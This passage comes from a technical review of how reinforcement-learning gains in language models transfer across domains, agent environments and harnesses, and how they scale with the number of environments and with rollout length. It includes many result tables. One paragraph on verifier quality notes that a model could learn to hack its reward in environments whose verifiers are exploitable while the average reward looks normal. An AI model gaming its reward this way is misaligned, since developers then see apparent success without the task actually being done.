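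The formula depends on strong simplifying assumptions. All tasks share one fixed list of strategies, and the model's internal representation of each problem stays the same throughout training. The training problems don't overlap in that representation, so they can't interfere with one another. Training uses a small KL penalty, which the theory shrinks towards zero. The table also assumes that every working strategy is certain to succeed, whereas a real model often picks a sound method and then makes a mistake.

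Results on a programming problem from CodeContests fit this account well. The task was to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The original Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first, which makes the sum quick to compute. After training on mathematics and code, all 1,024 attempts failed because every program was too slow. On another problem, the same training raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 74. Both changes are consistent with the theory, but a developer could have predicted them only by knowing beforehand which strategies the model would use more often on each problem after training.

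### Extrapolating to other domains

Even if nobody can predict the direction of transfer in advance, a developer can measure scores on an outside benchmark during the run and extrapolate from them. Cheng and colleagues tried this for both Qwen runs, using three mathematics benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (programming) and ACPBench (planning). They fitted the S-shaped law and a log-linear law to scores up to step 200, continued training to step 350, and compared the new scores with the fitted curves. Because rollouts grew longer, the extra 150 steps brought total compute to nearly twice what it was at step 200.

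Both laws fitted the first 200 steps well, but neither predicted both continuations better than the other. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law. The run that included code levelled off, so the S-shaped law was more accurate on most benchmarks and on the average score, while the log-linear law predicted too much improvement. Doubling that run's compute from 4,000 GPU-hours would raise its AIME 2024 score by 6.6 percentage points according to the fitted log-linear law, but by 1.6 according to the S-shaped law.

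The forecasts were reliable for the three mathematics benchmarks and for the average over all five benchmarks, but unreliable for programming and planning. Because the average is weighted towards mathematics and smooths out irregular curves, a developer can't rely on its forecast to predict performance on planning.

The fitted ceilings outside mathematics were especially unstable. For the run with code, the S-shaped curve's fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. For the run on mathematics alone, the fitted ceiling was 100%, and the curve's midpoint was beyond a million GPU-hours. These runs, like most of the chess runs, were too short to identify a ceiling.

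The theory offers limited support for longer forecasts. It holds only locally, and its derivation of the two laws uses a single training problem. The derivation also assumes that every test problem benefits from the training, so it doesn't cover benchmarks where performance gets worse.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

For agents, a change of environment can also change the available actions and the form of the observations. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. WebShop is a simulated shopping site, SearchQA is question answering with a search engine, TextCraft is a crafting game, ALFWorld is a set of household tasks, and BabyAI is a grid world. The table gives the 7B model's scores, averaged over eight attempts at each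 task.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. For the 3B model, the gains were 50.7 and 3.3 points. A large gain in the training environment didn't necessarily come with a large gain elsewhere. Training in ALFWorld improved the 7B model's score there by 65.4 points, the largest gain in any training environment, but added only 3.1 points elsewhere. Training in SearchQA produced the smallest gain in the training environment, 14.9 points, but added 5.9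 elsewhere.

The original agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into WebShop's search bar. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details instead, which may help explain why its WebShop score rose by 18.5 points.

The effect of training on BabyAI is harder to explain. It cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI listing the available actions at every step, which the agent comes to depend on. But the 3B model trained with the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. A researcher who had tested the training on the 3B model first would have expected the 7B model to gain about 13 points, but it lost about 18.

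When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model only on WebShop's easy tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, so testing on harder tasks in the same environment would not have revealed the problem. Training in a second environment usually did little harm to performance in the first. For example, an agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft still scored 86.3 on WebShop. However, the order of training affected performance in environments the agent had never seen. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order.

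In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found mostly losses. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. Because the model almost never succeeded in two of these environments, they first fine-tuned it on example rollouts from all of them except Sokoban. They then trained it in one environment for 150 steps, with three repeats of each experiment. The table gives success rates in percent.

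| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All twelve scores outside the training environment fell, by just over 4 points on average. With a different starting model, which had received only a short run of RL in WebShop, four of six scores fell.

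The two studies got opposite results even for the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score by 5.7 points in Xi's 7B model and lowered it by 7.8 points in Liu's. The starting models may explain much of this difference, since Liu's had just been trained on WebShop and could lose what it had recently learned. In both studies, the effects on other tasks were small compared with the gains on the training tasks.

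Liu and colleagues also extended training in Sokoban from 150 to 300 steps, which raised the gain there from 35.7 to 68.4 points. Over the same period, the WebShop score rose by 2.9 points, while the ALFWorld score fell by 2.5 and the SciWorld score by 3.3. An accurate forecast of the Sokoban curve would not have predicted these changes on the other three tasks.

Another comparison shows that in-distribution validation can badly mislead a developer choosing between agents. Starting from the model with the short WebShop run, the researchers trained one agent in ALFWorld with step-by-step reasoning and another without it. The agent without reasoning did slightly better in ALFWorld, gaining 51.2 points against 47.2. But it lost nearly all its ability in WebShop, where it succeeded 0.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the agent with reasoning.

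Liu and colleagues suggest that agents keep more of their outside skills when the training environment shows them a lot of information and requires long plans. SciWorld and Sokoban, which damaged outside skills the least, both scored high on planning. Sokoban also showed the most information, but SciWorld showed less than WebShop. The researchers measured planning by the average number of actions per rollout, counting failures as 50. The evidence for planning is thin because ALFWorld, which did the most damage, scored 42.0, close to SciWorld's 43.5. With only four environments, many other properties could produce the same ranking, and the researchers call their evidence indicative.

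They tested the idea about information more directly by adding irrelevant details to the agent's observations in half of the training rollouts. This raised 11 of 15 scores on tasks outside training and lowered three. After WebShop training, for example, the ALFWorld score was 25.8% with the added details and 17.0% without them. After ALFWorld training, the added details hardly changed the WebShop score.

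Both studies used small models in text simulations, and each run covered a narrow set of tasks, so their results are a poor guide to what a large model would gain from a broader set of tasks. The next section covers the effect of adding environments.

### A case of broad transfer within coding

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) report that a much larger model improved on every outside benchmark. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 software repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the model's work passed, or zero if it broke any existing behaviour covered by the tests.

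| Benchmark | Tasks | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Four of these benchmarks came out after the researchers had collected the training tasks. Two of the benchmarks also used a harness (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) that the model had never trained with. SWE-Marathon tasks involve building complete systems, which can take an agent hours, far longer than anything in training. Successes on SWE-Marathon rose only from one to five, but the combined improvement across all the benchmarks is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of tasks.

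The model seems to have learned to finish tasks it could already nearly do. Before RL, its typical failed attempt on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In the cases Mehta and colleagues examined, the original model had dropped a requirement, tested too little, broken something that worked or relied on an unchecked assumption. The trained model avoided these mistakes on the same tasks. Avoiding them is useful in almost any coding job, which would explain why the gains carried over to other benchmarks, while skills from BabyAI didn't carry over to shopping.

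The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks. They report a single training run and no tests outside coding, and they made no forecast. The gains ranged from 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points on benchmarks that all measure coding agents, so a developer who correctly expected improvement on every benchmark still would not have known how large each gain would be.

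## Does training in more environments make the returns larger or easier to forecast?

Training in more environments usually makes the gains on unfamiliar tasks larger, though the choice of environments can matter more than the number. There is much less evidence that it makes the gains easier to forecast. The best evidence comes from an October 2026 study that fitted a law for how the gains depend on the number of environments, then used it to forecast the result of a larger run. The forecast was accurate, but the larger run also differed in other ways.

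### Three meanings of environment scaling

Researchers use "environment scaling" to mean three different things. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) separates them by what the developer adds to training. For an agent that learns to shop on a simulated website, the developer could collect more rollouts of the same purchases, write new purchase requests for the same site, or build new sites where the search tool, the checkout rules or the error messages work differently. Only the new sites count as new environments under the paper's definition, because only they change the rules of interaction. Two sites with different code still count as one environment if an agent couldn't tell them apart by using them.

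The paper argues that agents need practice under many sets of rules to cope with unfamiliar ones. It is a position paper without experiments, so evidence for this claim has to come from other work. Its definition is stricter than the ones many experimenters use.

### From one environment to 256

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) introduces 400 environments built by hand. Each is a small program that generates problems and checks the answers. In one, the program picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The program checks the answer by differentiating it, so it never has to solve the problem itself. In others, the model sorts lists, fills in Sudoku grids or finds paths through networks. The model always reads a question and writes an answer, so on the strict definition some of these are closer to new tasks than to new environments.

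Each environment adjusts its difficulty separately:

1. Training starts at the easiest level, which for sorting means a list of about three numbers.
2. The system tracks the model's accuracy at the highest level it has unlocked.
3. After at least eight problems' worth of rollouts at that level, the system checks the accuracy. At 90% or more, it unlocks the next level. Either way, it starts a new count.
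4. New problems come in equal shares from the four highest unlocked levels.

Unlocking harder levels as the model improves keeps most groups of rollouts informative. When the researchers limited sorting to its two easiest levels, the model mastered them and learning stopped. A very wide fixed range included too many problems that the model couldn't solve. No single range suits a large collection of environments. After 400 steps on 256 environments, the highest unlocked levels ran from 0 to 12, and a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment gave worse results for all four models tested.

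One experiment was designed to isolate the effect of the number of environments. It used nested collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each containing all the smaller ones. The same four models, a 7B base model and three 1.5B models, were trained on each collection with identical settings. Two of the 1.5B models had already been through a lot of RL. The test used 50 problems from each of 50 environments that were in none of the collections. For all four models, training on larger collections gave better accuracy on these held-out environments.

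A single environment can generate endless new problems of increasing difficulty, so a shortage of problems can't explain why training in one environment did worse. But sorting a longer list mostly takes more of the same procedure, so the model gets little practice at the trial and error that a Sudoku needs. If RL mainly makes rewarded strategies more common, as Cheng and colleagues argue, then training in one environment mainly reinforces the few strategies that work there.

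The comparison used one fixed set of environments at each size, so the single-environment result depends partly on which environment was used. Zeng and colleagues say their finding echoes work on game-playing agents by Cobbe and colleagues (2020), who introduced the Procgen games. The parallel is loose, because Procgen varies the levels within each game, and new levels under the same rules are new tasks rather than new environments.

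A larger experiment tested whether the gains carry over to ordinary benchmarks. It started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Training in all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, code and logic by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU-hours raised it by only 0.49. The new run also changed the kind of problems and introduced adaptive difficulty, so the difference can't all be attributed to the number of environments.

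### Dividing a fixed number of coding problems

A developer with a fixed number of problems can put them all in one environment or spread them over several. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, compared these choices using problems written by a language model. They had four environments:

- Induction: write a program that turns the given inputs into the given outputs.
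- Deduction: predict what a given program will output.
- Abduction: find an input that makes a given program produce a given output.
- Fuzzing: find a valid input that makes a program fail its test.

One experiment compared Qwen3-8B trained on 20,000 induction problems with Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 problems from each of four environments. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the four-environment model had slightly lower pass@1 but higher pass@10 than the induction-only model. It also did better on mathematics, which neither model had trained on. The induction-only model overfitted to easy programming problems and got worse on medium ones, while the four-environment model did not.

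Training in the single environment is still slightly better for a developer who needs a correct program on the first attempt, probably because induction most closely resembles the benchmark.

The researchers also compared the four-environment mixture with 25,000 real programming-contest problems. Training on the mixture's 20,000 synthetic problems gave both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B higher pass@10 on LiveCodeBench and better results in mathematics. This comparison is less clean because the problems differ in origin as well as variety. But adding more real problems didn't help much, as runs with 25,000 and 81,000 both levelled off early.

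### Varying the harness

Developers can also keep the tasks the same and vary the harness through which an agent acts. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this a separate dimension from environments. Under the strict definition, though, changing what an agent can see and do would often count as creating a new environment.

The researchers divided a harness into five parts: the system prompt, the tools, the format of observations, the handling of past context and the workflow. They wrote three versions of each part. One version of the tools, for example, replaces meaningful names with opaque ones and adds decoys that do nothing. The versions can be combined in 3⁵ = 243 ways, and the researchers chose 18 of these combinations for training. Among the 18, each version of one part appears exactly twice with each version of every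 other part.

The table gives success rates averaged over three benchmarks of office and computer tasks, after GRPO training for the same number of steps. The first column of results covers 18 combinations that the models hadn't trained with. The second covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, which has a different design.

| Model | Training | Unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
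| Qwen3-4B | None | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 harness | 31.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18 harnesses | 40.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 30.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 harness | 39.1% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 18 harnesses | 44.4% | 41.2% |

In-distribution validation would not have shown most of this benefit. On one benchmark, the 30B model scored 59.8% with the original harness after training with one harness, and 59.6% after training with 18. With the unseen combinations, it scored 48.1% after training with one harness and 58.6% after training with 18.

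Training the 4B model on all 243 harnesses gave worse results than training it on the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the combinations used in the test. Both runs had the same budget of 300 steps with 16 tasks each, so the model trained on all 243 had far less practice with each harness, about 20 groups of rollouts instead of about 267.

The choice of harnesses also mattered. On one benchmark, the 4B model scored 52.8% after training with the balanced set of 18 harnesses and 47.9% after training with a random set of 18. Training with three well-chosen harnesses gave 48.8%, slightly better than the random 18.

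### When more environments stop helping

The first environments added often bring the largest gains. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as training grew from no environments to 1,978, with marked jumps between 10 and 500 environments and smaller gains after that. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports the steepest improvement between 0 and 20 environments, but its models learned by imitating solutions, so the result may not carry over to RL.

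*EnvFactory* (2026), which combines imitation with RL, also reports diminishing returns, based on a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. This is weak evidence because the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the gain per environment could have stayed the same.

Adding environments can also make performance worse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, trained agents on up to 200 kinds of environment that show their state as images. With total compute fixed, performance rose and fell as the number of environments grew.

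Part of the cause was interference between environments, which depended on how they presented information. In one experiment, the researchers converted the images to text and kept the rules the same. With text, separate models each trained in one environment scored 70.4 on average, and a single model trained on the mixture scored 69.5. With images, the separate models averaged 48.4 and the single model scored 43.2. The researchers also found that, with images, the parameter updates for some pairs of environments pointed in strongly opposing directions, so a step that improved performance in one tended to reduce it in the other.

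A forecaster using only the rules of these environments would therefore have expected the same interference in both versions. The researchers got better results by selecting 30 of the 200 environments, looking for ones that needed different abilities and whose updates didn't conflict.

Mixtures can also improve one skill while weakening another outside the training set, as Cheng and colleagues found with programming and tool use.

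### A law in the number of environments

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the value of environments, tasks and rollouts in the same experiments. They counted two environments as different if their tools, internal state, responses or verifier interface differed. They varied the amount of one kind of data over a 32-fold range, held the other two fixed, and fitted

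$$L = L_\infty + \frac{K}{D^{\alpha}}$$

L is the negative logarithm of the success rate on held-out tasks, and D is the number of environments, the number of tasks, or the number of rollouts per task-environment pair. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large D became. K and α are fitted constants, and α sets how quickly the avoidable loss, L − L∞, shrinks as D grows.

The exponents below are for Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a Python tool. The other columns follow from them.

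| What increases | α | Fall in avoidable loss per doubling | Increase needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14 times |
| Rollouts per combination | 0.11 | 7% | about 550 times |

The exponents were in the same order in all 21 settings, which covered several models, two RL algorithms and five domains. The researchers claim only this order, not the exact values. Adding tasks brought almost no gain when there were few environments.

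The mathematics environments were all variants of a Python tool. In one, variables persist between calls, and in another, output stops after 200 characters. These differences are much like the ones between Bai's harnesses. The researchers used coding agents to compare such variants with new software projects. They kept the total at 64 environments but replaced the variants of one project with 8 variants of each of 8 projects. The success rate on projects outside training rose from 18.0% to 26.1%.

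In the domains where new worlds (projects, apps or websites) could be separated from variants of the same world, α was 0.44 for new worlds and 0.28 for variants, which is barely above the 0.24–0.27 for tasks. Changing only the content of an environment, such as its random seed, gave 0.07. Doubling the number of environments could therefore have very different effects depending on what kind are added, and a developer can't apply the law without knowing which kind they are.

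### What environments cost

The best kind of data to buy depends on its price as well as its exponent. In He and colleagues' experiments, automatically generating an environment cost about $4, a task about $0.20, and a rollout about $0.02. Where variants of a world and new tasks have similar exponents, tasks are the better buy. New worlds remain the best buy up to about $40 each, but the researchers think a real software project with a working harness and verifier probably costs more than that.

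Synthetic data also have limits. The researchers mixed real and synthetic data in different proportions to find where performance fell 5% below that of real data alone. This happened at about nine synthetic environments for every real one. The ratio was 3.4 for tasks and only 1.4 for rollouts. The researchers suggest that the ratio is highest for environments because they are running programs, so many mistakes show up as soon as an agent uses them.

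But a program can run perfectly and still be a poor environment. Zeng and colleagues tried using leading language models to build their environments but found it hard to maintain quality without human help, mainly because of ambiguous instructions, unreliable problem generators and verifiers that couldn't handle the variety of answers models give. So they built all 400 by hand. They describe the result as far more cost-efficient than DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems that took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build, but they don't estimate the cost of their own labour.

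Faulty verifiers become harder to avoid as the number of environments grows. If each environment independently had a 2% chance of having an exploitable verifier, a set of 400 would contain eight such verifiers on average, and the chance of having none would be about 0.03%. A model could learn to hack its reward in the affected environments while the average reward across all 400 looked normal.

### Do more environments improve forecasts?

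The evidence so far shows that training in more environments can increase the gains, but not that it makes them easier to forecast. Averaging over many environments should smooth the curve, as averaging over many tasks does. Adaptive difficulty and interference between environments work against this. If the problems get harder whenever the model improves, accuracy on the training problems can stay flat throughout a successful run, so forecasters have to track scores on a fixed test instead.

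He and colleagues did test their law by extrapolation. They used 4B and 8B models, at up to 8 units of compute, to work out how best to divide a budget between model size and the three kinds of data. They then forecast the result for a 14B model at 32 units.

| Plan for the 14B model at 32 units | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Forecast for the recommended plan | 51.7% ± 1.6 |
| Result of the recommended plan | 51.3% ± 1.4 |
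| Result with most of the budget spent on rollouts | 42.9% ± 1.3 |
| Result with a plan adapted from Chinchilla | 47.3% ± 1.5 |

This is a good forecast at four times the largest compute used for fitting, but it is a single test in one domain. Compute, model size and all three kinds of data changed together, so errors in one part of the law could have offset errors in another. The plan called for 500 environments, but the researchers could generate only 384 with different structures, so they created the rest by reusing some of those structures in different worlds.

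Some of their preliminary runs fit the law less well. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate rose from 28.1% with 64 environments to 30.4% with 128. An exponent of 0.41 implies about 32.3% with 256 environments and 33.7% with 512, but the results were 31.2% and 31.5%. The gap at 256 could be noise, and 512 environments is more than the 384 distinct structures. Still, the gains levelled off sooner than the exponent implies, so long extrapolations would be too optimistic.

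Zheng and colleagues warned after their Craftax experiments that even a reliable law for one domain might not apply to another. In Cheng's runs, the programming forecast stayed unreliable even when the training included coding problems.

The experiment by He does show that forecasts need to account for the training data. The three plans for the 14B model used the same compute, so a forecast based only on compute would have been the same for all three, yet their results differed by up to 8.4 points.

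## What does a longer rollout do to the learning signal and its cost?

A longer rollout can let a model solve harder tasks, but each reward then takes more compute to obtain and provides less information about which decisions were good. Longer rollouts also make the returns harder to forecast, because small changes in skill, numerical accuracy or average length can have large effects over thousands of steps.

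### How success compounds

Suppose a task takes n steps, every step has to go right, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability per step, p | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.995 | 95% | 78% | 8.2% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Raising p from 0.99 to 0.995 multiplies the success rate on a 500-step task by twelve but adds only 5 percentage points on a 10-step task. A forecaster who knew that p would reach 0.995, give or take 0.001, could still only place the success rate on the 500-step task between 4.9% and 13.5%.

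The low success rate also slows learning by producing more uninformative groups. With 16 rollouts per task, about 90% of groups contain no success when the per-step success rate p is 0.99, compared with 26% when p is 0.995. A run's overall success rate can therefore stay almost flat for a long time and then climb quickly, even though the model improves at single steps throughout.

Real errors aren't independent. *h1* (2025) chains grade-school math problems so that later ones depend on earlier answers. After RL on single problems only, a model solved about 83% of them. If errors were independent, it should have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 58% of three-problem chains, but it solved 39% and 18%. Carrying results forward seems to be a separate skill that practice on single problems doesn't teach. Seeing its own earlier mistakes also causes a model to make more, according to *The Illusion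 of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which also found that larger models completed more turns. But an agent can sometimes notice and repair an error, and then pⁿ is too low.

It also isn't obvious what to use for n. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run with 98 agent actions, of which only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also turn a task that needs 20 operations into one that takes 80. The formula is useful for showing how sensitive long tasks are to small changes in skill, but not for predicting a score.

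### One reward for thousands of tokens

Because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, longer rollouts make its updates noisier. A simple case shows why. At each of T tokens, a model picks one of two equally likely options, which push the same parameter up or down by 1. Let sₜ be +1 or −1 accordingly. Only the first token affects the result, and the rollout's advantage A is +1 if that token was +1 and −1 if it was −1. The update from one rollout is then

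$$A\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t = s_1(s_1+s_2+\dots+s_T) = 1 + s_1(s_2+\dots+s_T)$$

The 1 is the useful signal, and it stays the same size however long the rollout is. The rest averages zero, but each irrelevant token adds 1 to its variance, for a total of T − 1. The standard deviation of this noise is therefore about 10 with 100 tokens and about 100 with 10,000.

Averaging over N rollouts divides that standard deviation by √N. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal therefore takes about 100 rollouts in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Each rollout in the second case is also 100 times longer, so an update of the same quality takes 10,000 times as many tokens.

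This is close to a worst case, because in a large network different tokens partly affect different parameters, and a long solution usually contains more than one useful decision. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment (working out which actions deserve credit for a result), concludes that variance does not scale with length by a universal multiplier. The variance also depends on how the effects of different actions correlate and on the baseline the algorithm subtracts from the reward.

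*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the variance of the final result following a given action can grow exponentially with length. That can't be true of a pass-or-fail reward, whose variance never exceeds 0.25, though the gradient can still get much noisier. The paper is more convincing about the baseline. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which measures how well the model does from the start of the task. By the fortieth action, one rollout may be nearly finished and another nearly hopeless, so the same mean is a poor baseline for the next action in either. The paper also notes that agents sample unlikely tokens more often as tool outputs accumulate, and that these tokens can produce very large gradients.

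### Small mismatches multiply

Numerical mismatch between the generating and training GPUs matters more in long rollouts, because the ratios between their token probabilities multiply:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t)}$$

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and its probability is conditional on everything before it. If the training copy's probability is 0.1% higher for each of 10,000 tokens, the product is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000. If the differences are equally large but random in direction, they mostly cancel. The logarithm of the product then has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, so the product is typically within about 10% of 1.

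At 32,000 tokens, the random differences would spread the product by only about 20%, while the consistent ones would change it by a factor of nearly 80 trillion. A developer who has measured only the average size of the mismatch can't tell which case applies.

Many algorithms avoid the product by correcting each token separately. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this leaves the probability of the preceding tokens uncorrected. The ratio for token 5,001 adjusts only the probability of that token given the first 5,000. The model may therefore be learning from the middle of a solution that the training copy would rarely have started.

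A few extreme tokens may matter more than the average. In the RL runs described in *LongCat-Next* (2026), a severe mismatch in a few tokens, or even one, often triggered collapse because all later tokens depended on them. Standard corrections only delayed the rise in entropy by a few steps. Corrections that average over the whole rollout could miss the problem. For example, if one token has a ratio of 9 and the other 9,999 have a ratio of 1, the geometric average is 1.0002. Strict filtering worked better.

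Longer rollouts are more likely to contain such a token. If it occurs once in 100,000 tokens, it affects about 1% of 1,000-token rollouts but 27% of 32,000-token rollouts. At the longer length, a filter that discards whole rollouts would waste over a quarter of the compute spent generating them.

According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), the mismatch also changes as the model trains, and a surge in average response length is an early warning of instability. The paper proposes halving the learning rate at regular intervals, starting when that surge appears. A forecast that assumes a fixed learning rate would not describe such a run.

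### When rollouts get longer during training

If rollouts are ten times longer throughout a run, the same number of updates takes about ten times the compute. On a logarithmic compute axis, this moves the curve to the right without changing its slope. If rollouts keep getting longer during the run, the slope changes too.

Suppose the cost of update number u is proportional to uᵏ. The total compute for U updates is then

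$$C \propto \int_0^U u^k\,du = \frac{U^{k+1}}{k+1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad U \propto C^{1/(k+1)}$$

If the error rate falls as U⁻ᵇ, it follows that

$$\text{error} \propto C^{-b/(k+1)}$$

The scaling exponent for compute is therefore the exponent for updates divided by k + 1. If gains are log-linear, the improvement from each tenfold increase in compute is also divided by k + 1. The table shows the effect of a hundredfold increase in compute if b = 0.3.

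| Growth in cost per update | k | Increase in updates | Error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 times | 0.25 |
| Square root of the number of updates | 0.5 | 22 times | 0.40 |
| Proportional to the number of updates | 1 | 10 times | 0.50 |
| Square of the number of updates | 2 | 4.6 times | 0.63 |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average rollout grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 updates, so k was close to 1. Those updates used more than nine times as many tokens as they would have at the original length. The compute per token also rises somewhat with length, because each new token is computed from more earlier text.

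The derivation assumes that an update is equally useful at any rollout length. But a model may be improving partly because it reasons for longer, in which case holding the length down would save compute and lose some of the gain. The derivation also assumes that k stays fixed. If rollouts stop growing when they reach the length limit, k falls to zero and the curve gets steeper, so a forecast fitted to the growth phase will be too low. A forecast fitted while length is stable will be too high if length then starts to grow.

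There is limited evidence that lengthening a fixed horizon, the number of steps over which actions can earn credit, mostly shifts scaling curves. Hilton and colleagues varied the horizon from 1 step to 256 in their digit-labelling task. The agent got its reward for each label immediately, but they made the algorithm share credit for it among earlier, unrelated actions. A longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient, rather than the exponent, in the law for the best model size. However, that law predicts model size rather than performance, and the task was artificial.

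### ScaleRL with a larger length limit

Khatri and colleagues compared two limits on rollout length for their 8B model. The standard limit was about 14,000 tokens, with 12,000 for reasoning and 2,000 for the solution. The larger limit was about 32,000 tokens.

| Limit on rollout length | Ceiling, A | Exponent, B | Midpoint, C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
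| 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |

The larger limit slowed early progress but raised the fitted ceiling. The researchers attribute the slower start to both a lower B and a higher C_mid, but B barely changed. The midpoint, C_mid, rose by a factor of 4.4, although the limit was only 2.3 times larger.

If both runs started with a pass rate of 0.30, the fitted curves give these results:

| GPU-hours | 14,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
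|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 8,000 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 32,000 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 64,000 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

A developer who compared the two limits at 8,000 GPU-hours would see the shorter one leading by 16 points and would probably choose it. But the curves cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours, or about 28,000 with a starting pass rate of 0.40. The run with the longer limit eventually overtook the other on both the held-out training problems and AIME, and the curve fitted to its early part correctly predicted the later results. So the trial has to be long enough to fit a curve, and the developer has to compare the curves instead of the latest scores. The ceilings differ by 0.035, which is not much larger than the researchers' error margin of 0.02.

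Truncation, when a rollout hits the length limit before the model finishes, was the clearest warning of instability. With 768 rollouts per update, runs in which 10–15% of rollouts were truncated typically got worse and didn't recover without intervention. Truncated rollouts reduce the effective batch size, so each update is based on less evidence.

In stable ScaleRL runs on the 8B model, fewer than 5% of rollouts were truncated for over 90% of training. With 2,048 rollouts per update, the truncation rate sometimes approached 7%, but enough complete rollouts remained to keep training stable. The rate stayed mostly below 2% with the larger length limit and with the larger Scout model. A forecaster can monitor truncation during a run and stop trusting the fitted curve if the rate climbs towards 10%.

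ScaleRL controls rollout length by interrupting the model at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens. It inserts a sentence telling the model that time is up and to give its final answer. Varying the point teaches the model to handle different amounts of reasoning.

The researchers also tried a length penalty, which they added to the reward for correct answers:

$$\text{penalty} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{14{,}000 - \text{length}}{2{,}000} - 1,\; -1,\; 0\right)$$

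The length penalty is zero for answers up to 12,000 tokens, −0.5 at 13,000 and −1 at 14,000, and clipping keeps it between −1 and 0. A correct answer normally gets a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 14,000 tokens gets 0, still more than a wrong one. In a run of 16,000 GPU-hours, replacing interruptions with this penalty didn't improve performance.

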